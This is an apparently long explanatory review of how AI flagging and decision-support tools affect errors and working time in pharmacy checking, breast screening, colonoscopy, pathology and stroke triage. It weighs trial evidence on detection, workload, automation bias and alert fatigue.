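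Overall accuracy gives equal weight to rejecting a correct vial and sending a patient home with the wrong medicine. When the table's rows are combined, pharmacists missed about 5% of wrong drugs with the uncertainty chart, 9% with the plain verdict and 19% with no help. They wrongly rejected about 8% of correct vials with the chart and about 5% with either the plain verdict or no help. In this experiment, showing uncertainty led to roughly two more needless rejections for each additional wrong drug caught, which most pharmacists would surely accept.

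In a real pharmacy, the trade-off would look much worse, because wrong drugs are rare. Lester and colleagues cite an estimate that dispensing errors affect 1.5% of prescriptions. If only 1.5% of vials were wrong and the pharmacists' rates stayed the same, they would needlessly reject about 40 vials for each extra error they caught. In practice the rates would change, because a network working at its normal accuracy would give far fewer false alarms. The experiment therefore can't show which display a pharmacy should choose.

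When the AI wrongly rejected a correct vial, pharmacists who saw its plain verdict accepted the vial 81.2% of the time, 13 percentage points less often than pharmacists with no help. Rejecting a correct vial because of the AI's verdict is a commission error, which the basic pharmacy model left out. The harm is usually limited to a delay while somebody checks or refills the vial.

The opposite mistake, in which the AI approves a wrong drug, is the dangerous one. Lester and colleagues conclude that showing uncertainty protected pharmacists against it, since they rejected 83.3% of such vials, compared with 76.7% under the plain verdict. But each pharmacist saw only two of these vials, so the percentages represent 25 correct decisions out of 30 and 23 out of 30. Those are far too few decisions to show that one display protects pharmacists better, or that pharmacists paid less attention to vials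 the AI had approved.

The other results are close to the pharmacy model's assumptions that a pharmacist catches 80% of errors unaided and 95% of flagged ones. If the pharmacists with the uncertainty chart had checked only the vials the AI rejected, 38 out of 100, they would have caught about 88% of the wrong drugs, compared with 81% for pharmacists working unaided and 95% for those who checked every vial with the chart. This rough estimate depends on the AI's sensitivity of 92%, which the researchers set when they chose the images.

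### Did the pharmacists become faster?

Pharmacists who saw the AI's uncertainty decided faster than those who saw the plain verdict in all four situations:

- When the AI correctly rejected a wrong drug, they took 5.41 seconds, compared with 6.33.
- When the AI wrongly rejected the right drug, they took 7.61 seconds, compared with 9.28.
- In the two situations where the AI accepted the vial, the pairs were 5.80 against 7.72 seconds and 4.82 against 5.08.

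Pharmacists were also faster with the uncertainty chart than with no help, except when the AI wrongly rejected the right drug. The plain verdict didn't save time in any situation. So the version with the chart seems to have reduced missed errors and saved time, even in a full check.

Both comparisons have weaknesses. The two groups with AI help saw the same images, but they were different people, with only 15 in each. The group given the plain verdict was older (43 on average, compared with 36), and five of its members had worked for more than 20 years, compared with one in the other group. Age alone might account for a second or two. The comparison with unaided work is partly within the same people, but the images were different, and the unaided set may have been harder or easier. Every pharmacist also saw the images within a set in the same order.

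Any time saved would be small. An average US community pharmacy fills about 1,215 prescriptions a week, so saving one second on each would free about 20 minutes. Matching the pills is also only part of the check, since the pharmacist must look for drug interactions and make sure the directions are right. Halving the share of wrong drugs that reach patients would matter much more than saving 20 minutes a week.

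The pharmacists kept looking at the pills after the AI gave them a verdict. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025) used webcams to track the eyes of the same 30 people. With AI help, about 42% of checks began with a look at the AI's ticks and crosses. But pharmacists looked at the photograph of the filled vial about as often with the plain verdict as without help (an average of 4.3 times compared with 4.4), and slightly more often with the uncertainty chart (5.1). When the AI's advice was wrong, they spent longer on the photograph, a median of 1.30 seconds compared with 0.81.

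These pharmacists still looked at everything a full check requires, though they may not have noticed everything they looked at. They were also taking part in an experiment where one vial in four was wrong.

The two papers cover the same pharmacists but reach different conclusions. Tsai and colleagues favour the simpler display, arguing that the uncertainty chart may overload pharmacists because it made them look longer at the pills. Lester and colleagues favour the chart, because pharmacists who saw it decided faster and caught more wrong drugs. They disagree partly about what a longer look means. An extra tenth of a second spent on the pills may be a burden, but it may equally be when a pharmacist notices the wrong imprint. The recorded looks add up to only about two seconds of a decision that took at least five, so they can't explain the difference in speed. Because a wrong drug can harm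 a patient, the catch rate seems the better guide, though 15 people per display is thin evidence for either design.

### Should the advice come before or after the decision?

Pharmacists in that experiment saw the AI's verdict before they decided, whereas AI Consult gives feedback afterwards. The order affects time as well as errors, because advice can shorten a check if it comes first but can only add time once the check is complete.

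Professionals who see an AI's advice before making a decision may anchor on a wrong answer. If they see it afterwards, they can form their own judgement first but may be reluctant to change it. Experiments on doctors and vets have given conflicting results. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of them. In a study by Yin and colleagues, physicians who saw the AI's advice after making their own diagnosis engaged with it more deeply and were more accurate than those who saw it first. In a study by Fogliato and colleagues, veterinary radiologists read X-rays more accurately when they saw the AI's findings first. Those who had already given an answer rarely changed it and found the AI less useful.

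The results may conflict less than they appear to. Lester and colleagues add that the veterinary radiologists who decided first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. Agreeing less often helps when the AI is often wrong but hurts when it is usually right, so the better order probably depends on how accurate the AI is compared with the professional, and perhaps on how much work it takes to revise an answer.

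Penda's team first tried running the checks only when the patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the next steps to the patient and found it uncomfortable to take them back. The team then ran the checks as the clinician left each field, so the advice came after the clinician had formed a view but before anyone else had acted on it.

Kim and colleagues ran their own experiment with 50 US pharmacists, using the same kind of pill-checking task and again lowering the AI's accuracy to 79%. In one set of 100 vials, the pharmacists saw the AI's verdict from the start. In another, they decided first, and the AI interrupted only if its verdict differed from theirs. In a third, they worked without AI. After each vial with AI help, they learned whether they and the AI had been right, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 100.

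The main outcome was how much trust changed from one vial to the next. The average change was 6.1 points when the AI's verdict came first and 5.6 when it came afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance. Trust changed much more when the AI interrupted, by about 16 points, compared with about 3 when it silently agreed. However, the AI interrupted only when it disagreed with the pharmacist, and in this experiment that usually meant the AI was wrong. An AI mistake would reduce trust no matter when the advice came, so the 16-point change isn't good evidence about timing.

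The paper also concludes that trust fell most when the AI challenged a pharmacist who had correctly accepted a vial. This is plausible, but the labels in its results table don't fit the study's design. In each set, the pharmacists should have seen about 800 correct vials that the AI wrongly rejected, but the table lists fewer than 100. If two labels are swapped, the largest fall in trust followed a different kind of mistake.

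In the same table, only 194 of about 1,030 interruptions came after the pharmacist had made a mistake, so roughly four in five were false alarms. A professional who is right about 95% of the time will mostly be right when a less accurate AI disagrees. The AI stayed silent on another 51 mistakes because it had made the same ones. If it had worked at its normal accuracy of 98.5%, and its errors had been unrelated to the pharmacists', nearly four in five interruptions would have been correct. An experiment with a deliberately weakened AI may therefore make advice after the decision look more irritating than it would be in practice.

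None of this shows which order leads to fewer errors in pharmacy, or which is faster. The trial-listing site Syfrah describes what appears to be the same experiment, whose stated aim was to test whether the timing of advice reduces task time and improves accuracy and trust. The software recorded every decision and how long it took, but the 2026 paper reports only the trust results.

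## Where do the time savings in medical image reading come from?

European breast screening programmes could save time by using software to replace one of their two readings of each mammogram, whereas a pharmacist who looks at every vial can save time only by looking faster. Screening has produced the strongest evidence so far that one tool can reduce both errors and work, but the two reductions come largely from different features of the system.

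### The MASAI trial

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes MASAI, a randomised trial in the Swedish national screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers assigned 105,934 women either to the usual two readings or to readings supported by Transpara, an AI system that scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of mammograms at each score. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or higher. Radiologists saw the score from the start but were told to turn on the marks only at the end of each reading. They alone decided whether to recall a woman for more tests.

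*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find but that were detected before the next screening or within two years.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
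| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists with AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and sent hardly any more healthy women for tests.

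MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which means it tested whether the AI method was at worst slightly less good than the old one. The researchers decided in advance to accept the AI method if they could rule out a rise in interval cancers of more than 20%. The ratio between the groups was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the method passed, but the data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), a news item from *The Lancet*, overstates this result by presenting the 12% difference as a reduction due to AI.

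The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant but hard to interpret. Random assignment should have put about the same number of cancers in both groups, but by the end of follow-up, doctors had diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, and only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. If the other 65 aren't due to chance, they could include cancers that the next screening would have found, which were therefore diagnosed earlier, and cancers that would never have caused harm, which is called overdiagnosis. Both kinds raise sensitivity, because every cancer found at screening counts as a success. If radiologists with AI had found only 11 more cancers at screening, sensitivity would have been about 77%.

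The types of extra cancer found are fairly reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of these were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. The least aggressive grade of these did not become more common. But MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer, so nobody yet knows how much the earlier diagnoses helped.

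### Finding more and reading less

The 44% fall in workload comes almost entirely from the rule that two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10 and one radiologist read the rest. In the AI group, 7.2% of mammograms scored 10, which gives about 1.07 readings per mammogram instead of 2, a cut of 46%. Meetings about difficult cases and a few hundred mammograms that the software could not score account for the difference between 46% and 44%. The saving therefore depended little on whether the software's marks were useful.

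The scores made that rule much safer than dropping the second reader for mammograms chosen at random. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, the mammograms that scored 10, which a second radiologist still read, contained 208 of the 244 cancers found at screening. Those that scored 1 to 7 contained six cancers, or about one for every 5,000 mammograms.

The scores may also have changed how radiologists read. Hernström and colleagues wanted them to create a "beneficial bias", making radiologists less inclined to dismiss a doubtful shadow on a high-scoring mammogram and less inclined to recall a healthy woman whose mammogram scored low. This deliberately uses something close to automation bias. The bias may explain part of the rise in detection, but the trial introduced the scores, the marks and single reading together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

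A British study comes closer to separating them. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on GEMINI, which followed 10,889 women in and around Aberdeen. Two people read every mammogram as usual. The software's result appeared only after they had decided, and only if it flagged a woman for recall and they had not. Reviewers looked again at these 1,345 mammograms, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers in addition to the 106 found by routine reading. This raised detection by 10.4% but also raised workload by 6%.

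The researchers also simulated a rule under which the software replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first that a mammogram looked normal. With this rule, the service would have cut workload by 37% and still found all 106 cancers. With both the rule and the extra review, it would have found the 11 additional cancers and cut workload by up to 31%, or 19% if three people reviewed each flagged case instead of one. The simulation assumes that people read mammograms the same way when they know no colleague will check them afterward, which is uncertain.

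Two other trials, described in the systematic review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, each changed only one thing. In AI-STREAM, Korean radiologists who already worked alone found 13.8% more cancers with AI support. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, software replaced one of two radiologists.

| Study | Role of the software | Human readings | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
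| AI-STREAM | Supports a single reader | No reader removed | +14% |
| GEMINI, live | Flags cases that two readers passed | +6% | +10% |
| GEMINI, simulated | Replaces the second reader on agreed negatives | −37% | No change |
| ScreenTrustCAD | Replaces one of two readers | One reader instead of two | +4% |
| MASAI | Scores, marks and single reading of most cases | −44% | +29% |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable because the countries, software and starting standards differ. But the pattern is what we would expect if helping readers mainly improved detection and nearly all the work saved came from removing a reader.

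### Does each reading become faster?

MASAI counted readings but did not time them. Total reading time would have risen only if readings with AI took over 79% longer than readings without it, so a large saving is very likely. Its size depends on how much the AI's scores and marks sped up or slowed down radiologists.

Laboratory experiments have found different effects of AI on reading time. *ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites one in which sensitivity rose from 83% to 86% but reading time hardly changed, at 146 seconds without AI and 149 with it. In *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence support system for breast cancer screening*, a Chinese experiment, median reading time fell from 215 seconds to 106 and sensitivity also rose. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* reports that radiologists in Singapore saved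 between 8 and 20 seconds per mammogram on average, and that the most junior doctors saved the most. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, median reading time fell from 6 seconds to 3, with no significant change in diagnostic accuracy.

A saving of 109 seconds can't carry over to Norway's screening programme, because radiologists there rarely spend that long on a reading. Half of all readings take 25 seconds or less.

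Several experiments suggest that radiologists save time mainly on images the software rates as low risk. *Impact of artificial intelligence support on accuracy and reading time* tested tomosynthesis, a kind of three-dimensional mammogram. The average reading time fell from 41 seconds to 36, but the saving reached 30% on the images with the lowest scores. The doctors in Singapore also saved more time on images without cancer. In the Chinese experiment, however, readers saved slightly more time on images with cancer.

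If a low AI score makes a radiologist read faster, part of the time saving comes from checking unflagged images less carefully. That may be sensible when very few of them show cancer, but radiologists can end up checking too little. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, AI support cut the average reading time from 21 seconds to 13. Specificity rose by 28%, but sensitivity fell by 7%, so readers seem to have become quicker to dismiss both harmless shadows and cancers. The test set contained far more cancers than a real screening day, so these figures may not apply in practice.

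The same paper mentions an earlier study in which AI lengthened readings from 63 seconds to 72. If the radiologists in MASAI had slowed down that much, their total reading time would still have fallen by about 36%.

### PRAIM: a "normal" label and a warning

In the German PRAIM study, two radiologists still read every mammogram. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analysed the study's data on 461,818 women at 12 sites. The software labelled about 57% of mammograms "normal" in the radiologist's list. It also had a "safety net" that warned radiologists when they passed a mammogram the software had rated highly suspicious. The warning marked the suspicious region, and the radiologist could change the decision or keep it.

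In PRAIM, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, a rise of 17.6%. Recalls were about the same, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. These figures depend on a large statistical adjustment, because the researchers did not assign women at random. Radiologists chose whether to open each mammogram in the AI software. Some read the "normal" ones there and switched to another program for the rest, which left the comparison group with more of the suspicious cases. The unadjusted detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0, a rise of 8%. The adjustment is reasonable and held up in several checks, but PRAIM is weaker evidence than MASAI. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, which makes the software.

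More than half of the extra cancers were in situ. Detection of invasive cancer rose by 7.8%, which could be due to chance, so the overall rise in detection may overstate the benefit to patients.

Radiologists saw 2,233 AI warnings and changed their decision 1,077 times. After further discussion, 541 women came back for tests and 204 had cancer, which is one cancer for every 11 warnings and about an eighth of all the cancers in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues say screening would have missed these cancers without the warnings, but the other radiologist might have caught some of them.

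Median reading times differed a great deal:

- 16 seconds for mammograms with the "normal" label
- 30 seconds for those with neither a label nor a warning
- 99 seconds for those the software considered highly suspicious

The software could not record times in the comparison group. An obviously healthy mammogram is quick to read with or without a label, so the 16 seconds don't show that the label saved any time.

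Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 mammograms that the software had labelled "normal", or 13 per 100,000. In the comparison group, where nobody saw the labels, they found 25 among 107,164 such mammograms, or 23 per 100,000. The label could have made them less careful. However, they recalled a slightly larger share of women from these mammograms in the AI group (1.2% against 1.1%), and their habit of switching programs could also have produced the difference.

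Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the "normal" mammograms, as in a flag-only check. Readings would have fallen by 57%, and detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, but screening would have missed the 20 cancers. At the average of 39 seconds per reading, reading every "normal" mammogram in the AI group twice took roughly 3,400 hours, or about 170 hours for each of those cancers. In GEMINI, rereading the flagged mammograms took each reviewer about 12 hours, or roughly one hour per cancer. The comparison is crude because the countries and software differ, but it explains why a service short of radiologists would want to stop reading low-risk mammograms.

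### What a saved reading is worth

Cutting the number of readings by, say, 44% frees a much smaller share of a radiologist's working week. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, collected staffing figures from all 16 breast centres in Norway. Even at a generous one minute per reading, reading screening mammograms took up only 9% of the radiologists' time. They spent the rest on other work, such as examining recalled women and patients with symptoms. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would therefore free 4.5% of their time, equivalent to about three full-time posts nationwide.

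More recalls could easily cancel that saving. Hovda and colleagues allow an hour of a radiologist's time for each recalled woman, which is the time needed for 60 readings. If AI raised Norway's recall rate from 3.2% to about 4.8%, the extra appointments would use up all the time saved. On the same assumptions, the 48,444 fewer readings in MASAI would save about 807 hours, and the 83 additional recalls would use only 83 of those hours.

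Extra recalls can take up much of the time saved when nobody reads the low-risk images. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that Elías-Cabot and colleagues screened 31,301 women in Spain, using software that excluded about two-thirds of the examinations from human reading. Detection rose by 15%, but so did recalls, and the method failed the study's non-inferiority test on recalls. For ordinary digital mammograms, the recall rate rose by 1.3 percentage points and workload fell by 62%. If the Norwegian times applied, the extra recalls would take up about three-fifths of the hours saved on reading. Some of those recalls found cancers, so this was useful work, but it still left fewer hours for other tasks.

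Hovda and colleagues suggest that the main benefit of AI in screening may be higher sensitivity rather than saved time. The Norwegian figures support that view for a country with enough radiologists to read everything twice. A programme with too few radiologists might still value the saved readings more than the higher sensitivity.

### The older marking software

Radiologists had software that marked mammograms, known as computer-aided detection, long before these trials. American regulators approved the first product in 1998, and within about ten years radiologists in the United States used the software on most screening mammograms. Large studies of its effect in ordinary clinics came after it began to spread. Fenton and colleagues found about a third more in situ cancers after clinics adopted it (a difference that could be due to chance) but no matching rise in invasive cancers. Other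 studies found more false alarms. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared more than 600,000 mammograms. Radiologists caught 85% of cancers with the software and 87% without it, and specificity was almost the same.

The number of false marks was probably a large part of the problem. If software puts one false mark on every mammogram and five women in a thousand have cancer, a radiologist has to dismiss 200 false marks for each cancer, and the correct mark looks just like the others. The warnings in PRAIM were far more selective. American radiologists also usually read alone, so the older software had no second reader to replace and could save time only by making each reading faster.

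### Marks during or after the reading

Regulators first approved the older software as a "second reader", which meant that the radiologist finished an ordinary reading, then turned on the software's marks and looked again. This leaves the first reading unaffected but can only add time. In concurrent reading, the marks are visible from the start, which could shorten the search but risks the radiologist neglecting everything outside them.

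Recent trials mix the two methods. In MASAI, readers saw the software's score at once and its marks at the end. In PRAIM, they saw the "normal" label before reading the images and the warning afterward. In GEMINI, the software showed nothing until both readers had finished.

Second looks add little time on average if the software flags few cases. PRAIM's warnings appeared on about 0.9% of mammograms. If each warning added 69 seconds, the difference between the median reading times for highly suspicious and ordinary mammograms, the average reading time would rise by only 0.6 seconds. GEMINI flagged 12.4% of cases for another look, which adds about 4 seconds per woman for each reviewer. These delays are small compared with the time a programme saves by dropping a second reading.

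The evidence on sensitivity is less clear. PRAIM's warnings and GEMINI's extra review both found cancers in images that radiologists had already cleared, so advice after the reading can help. But none of these trials compared it directly with advice during the reading, and the differences in detection between trials could be due to the software or the baseline standard of reading. A selective second-reader tool seems the safer choice for a programme that wants to keep a careful first reading, and it adds little time.

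### Polyps and lymph nodes

Colonoscopy is close to a full check, because the doctor has to examine the whole lining of the bowel with a camera, whatever the software marks. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises two randomised trials of software that marks possible polyps during the procedure. Both trials measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

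In a colonoscopy trial of 685 patients by Repici and colleagues, the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma rose from 40.4% without AI assistance to 54.8% with it, or about one more patient in every seven. The doctors' withdrawal time, the time they spend drawing the camera back and inspecting the bowel, did not change. In a trial of 1,058 patients by Wang and colleagues, the share rose from 20.3% to 29.1%, or about one more patient in every eleven.

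The gain in Repici and colleagues' trial came mainly from adenomas smaller than a centimetre, many of which would never become cancer. Neither trial measured whether fewer patients developed cancer. Every extra polyp also takes time to remove and examine, and a comparison of inspection times may not include that time. There is some evidence that doctors who get used to the software find fewer adenomas without it.

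Pathologists can stop searching a slide sooner when software outlines suspicious areas. In *Impact of Deep Learning Assistance on the Histopathologic Review of Lymph Nodes for Metastatic Breast Cancer* (Steiner, MacDonald and colleagues, 2018), six pathologists searched 70 digital slides for breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. With the software, they detected 91% of the small deposits known as micrometastases, compared with 83% without it. Their average time fell from 116 seconds to 61 on slides with micrometastases, and from 137 seconds to 111 on slides without cancer.

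A reader can stop searching after confirming a correct mark, because one deposit may be enough to show that the cancer has spread. On a healthy slide, the reader has to decide when to stop looking, which probably explains why the tool saved less time there. In a laboratory where most slides are healthy, the average saving would be closer to the 26 seconds saved on healthy slides than to 55. The experiment was small and came from researchers at Google, which developed the software, but it is one of the clearer examples of a tool that improved both detection and speed without removing a reader.

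### Moving urgent scans forward

When a stroke patient has a blocked artery in the brain, the whole purpose of a flag can be to save time. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial of software that detects probable blockages on scans and alerts the treatment team through a shared messaging system. Four American stroke centres started using it one after another, in random order. Among 243 treated patients, the procedure to remove the clot began about 11 minutes sooner with the software. The messaging may account for part of this saving, since it would have saved time even if a person had spotted the blockage. The trial was designed to measure delays and was not large enough to show whether patients recovered better.

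Moving one scan forward in the queue doesn't change the radiologist's total work, and it makes other patients wait longer. Suppose 15 scans are waiting and each takes six minutes to read. If software moves the last one to the front, that patient's result comes 84 minutes sooner, and each of the other 14 patients waits six minutes longer.

That is a good exchange if the scan at the front is urgent and the others are not. But an urgent scan that the software misses will wait longer than it would have without the software. If it is fifth in the queue and the software moves three later scans ahead of it, the radiologist reaches it 18 minutes later, and nothing on the list marks it as urgent.

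## What do people miss when a tool directs their attention?

If software misses an urgent scan, the scan can end up further back in the queue than it would have been without the software. Flags may similarly draw a reviewer's attention away from unmarked items, including those the tool missed. People may also start to dismiss flags after false alarms, change correct decisions because of wrong flags, and lose some of their skill at checking as they get used to the help. If these effects are large enough, a flagging tool makes the signed work less reliable. There is some evidence for each effect, but much of it comes from laboratory studies of students, and the effects on experienced professionals often look smaller.

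### Acting on an alarm and trusting silence

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, distinguish compliance with an alarm, which means acting when it sounds, from reliance on it, which means not acting while it is silent. A pharmacist complies with a tool by changing a prescription because the tool flagged it, and relies on the tool by letting an unflagged prescription through without reading it. A procedure in which people check only flagged items therefore requires them to rely on the tool.

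In theory, people's compliance with flags should depend only on how often flags are correct, and their reliance on the absence of a flag only on how often the tool is right not to flag an item. False alarms would then reduce compliance, misses would hurt people who rely on the absence of a flag, and a supplier could deal with each problem separately.

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students keep a drifting ball under control with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

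Students with the false alarms took 1.9 seconds to report a failure, compared with 0.8 seconds for those with no alarm, and they were worse at telling failures from normal readings. Students whose alarm missed failures did not do significantly worse on either measure than those with no alarm. The alarm that gave false alarms never missed a failure, so students using it could have ignored the gauge while the alarm was silent. But they steered worse in those periods, which suggests that they kept checking the gauge instead of relying on the alarm.

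Misses can still do harm. The researchers had told the students which kind of error to expect, and those with the miss-prone alarm went along with it only 5% of the time when it wrongly stayed silent. An alarm that misses one failure in twenty probably doesn't keep people alert the way one that misses four in five does.

*On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) tested an alarm system that produced both false alarms and misses. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images after seeing a red cue for "threat" or a green one for "no threat". The accuracy of the green cues did not affect how students responded to red ones. But students ignored the green cues when only 75% of the red cues were right, and began to rely on them only when 95% of the red cues were right.

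If professionals behave as the students did, a tool whose flags are often wrong may keep them checking everything, which protects reliability but saves no time. If the supplier then makes the flags more accurate, users could trust unflagged items more, even though the tool misses as many errors as before. This is a guess, because half of the students' images contained the target and the students learned after each image whether they had been right, which few professionals do.

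### The 70% threshold

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon reviewed 16 studies of imperfect alarms and other aids and concluded that an aid is likely to do more harm than good if it is right less than about 70% of the time. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, a 2025 paper, still cites a threshold of 70–75%.

Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, explain how Wickens and Dixon arrived at the 70% figure and repeat the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Wickens and Dixon scored 35 comparisons between people with and without an aid by whether the aid made performance significantly better, significantly worse or neither. They then fitted a straight line relating the scores to the aid's reliability. The line crossed zero, where an aid neither helps nor hurts, at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%. Rein and colleagues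 instead measured the size of each effect, using 12 studies, nine of them from the original review. Their line crossed zero at 65%, but with a wider interval, from 39% to 72%.

In the re-analysis, people did worse with the aid in only two of the 12 studies. Both came from the same research group, and both had participants do the task alongside another, such as monitoring a drone's systems while flying it. Without those two studies, there would be no threshold to estimate. It seems fair to read the 70% figure as a warning about poor aids for people doing several tasks at once, as staff in many pharmacies and clinics do.

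The 65% threshold is harder to apply where errors are rare, because reliability here means the share of all cases the tool gets right, including those it correctly leaves unflagged. The first pharmacy tool above classifies 947 of 1,000 prescriptions correctly, or 95%, although three in four of its flags are wrong. A tool that never flagged anything would score 98%. Rein and colleagues had this problem with software that warns air traffic controllers of possible conflicts between aircraft. The software passed the threshold comfortably when they counted every case where it correctly gave no warning, and failed when they counted none of those cases.

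Across the studies, there was no reliable link between a tool's precision (the share of its flags that are correct) and how much it helped. In one study, people searching for targets did much better with an aid even though only 23% of its alerts were right.

### Errors outside the marks

Some of the clearest evidence that marks can make people miss other errors comes from experiments by Kunar and colleagues, described in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. The researchers taught volunteers with no medical training to recognise a cancer on a mammogram, then gave them a long series of mammograms, few of which contained one. Volunteers who saw the software's marks found more of the correctly marked cancers than volunteers who worked without marks, but missed far more cancers when the mark was in the wrong place or the cancer had no mark.

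People may miss items because a bright red box attracts the eye whether or not they want to look at it. They may also stop searching too soon. Nobody remembers exactly where they have looked, so a searcher has to decide when to give up, and *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* (Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew, 2024) links relevant cues to giving up early.

In the 2022 experiments, the software correctly marked only 60% of the cancers. At that sensitivity, a loss of attention could outweigh the benefit of flags in the pharmacy model. A tool that catches 90% or more of errors leaves far fewer unmarked ones for people to overlook.

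Studies of professionals show less neglect of unflagged items. Radiologists in American clinics caught almost as large a share of cancers with the older marking software as without it, a much smaller loss than in the laboratory. The translators in QE4PE showed little sign of neglecting unhighlighted errors, perhaps because several had stopped trusting the highlights. Neither result rules out a moderate loss of attention, and a tool that professionals trust more could well cause a larger loss.

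### When the suggestion is wrong

A wrong suggestion can do more damage than a missing one, because it gives the professional a reason to doubt a correct judgement. The study by Dratsch and colleagues, with its simulated AI suggestions on mammograms, found very large effects. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
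|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. But the table compares two kinds of suggestion, so it doesn't show how the same radiologists would have rated those mammograms with no suggestion. The software also gave a complete answer, a category on the standard scale of suspicion, which is easier to copy than a flag that only marks an item for a second look.

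*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* comes closer to testing flags. Nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms, once with AI marks and once without, and some of the marks were false. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the falsely marked scans as unremarkable without the marks but only 23% with them. For moderately experienced readers the share fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. Each figure is based on only 30 readings, so a modest effect on the very experienced readers is still possible.

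Experience also reduced the harm from wrong AI feedback in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, where such feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers. Although the model performed poorly, its feedback improved overall accuracy in both groups. Licensed pharmacists also rejected more correct vials after incorrect advice from an AI to do so, but they still caught more wrong drugs with its help than without it.

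Wrong suggestions clearly cause errors, and they cause more among the people who most need help. Whether a tool does net harm depends on how often it is wrong, so an experiment that deliberately makes many suggestions wrong can't show whether a product with a much lower error rate does net harm. The results are still a reason not to give trainees a tool on the assumption that they will notice its mistakes.

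### Drug alerts that doctors dismiss

Prescribing software has produced alerts for long enough to show how professionals respond when they see too many. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* attributes the many false alarms in safety-related work to a "fail-safe approach", in which designers set thresholds very low so that the system misses as little as possible. People then respond to the alarms more slowly and less often.

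*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* reviews 23 studies of drug alerts. In each study, reviewers judged whether clinicians had been right to override the alerts. The share of overrides judged appropriate varies widely because the hospitals, software and standards differ.

| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides that were appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
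| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |
| Older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |

A high override rate may mean that the alerts are useless or that doctors are ignoring good advice. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 interaction alerts in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. Doctors overrode 60% of them, and about 68% of 496 sampled overrides were appropriate. The sample came from the 62 providers who overrode alerts most often, so it may not represent other providers.

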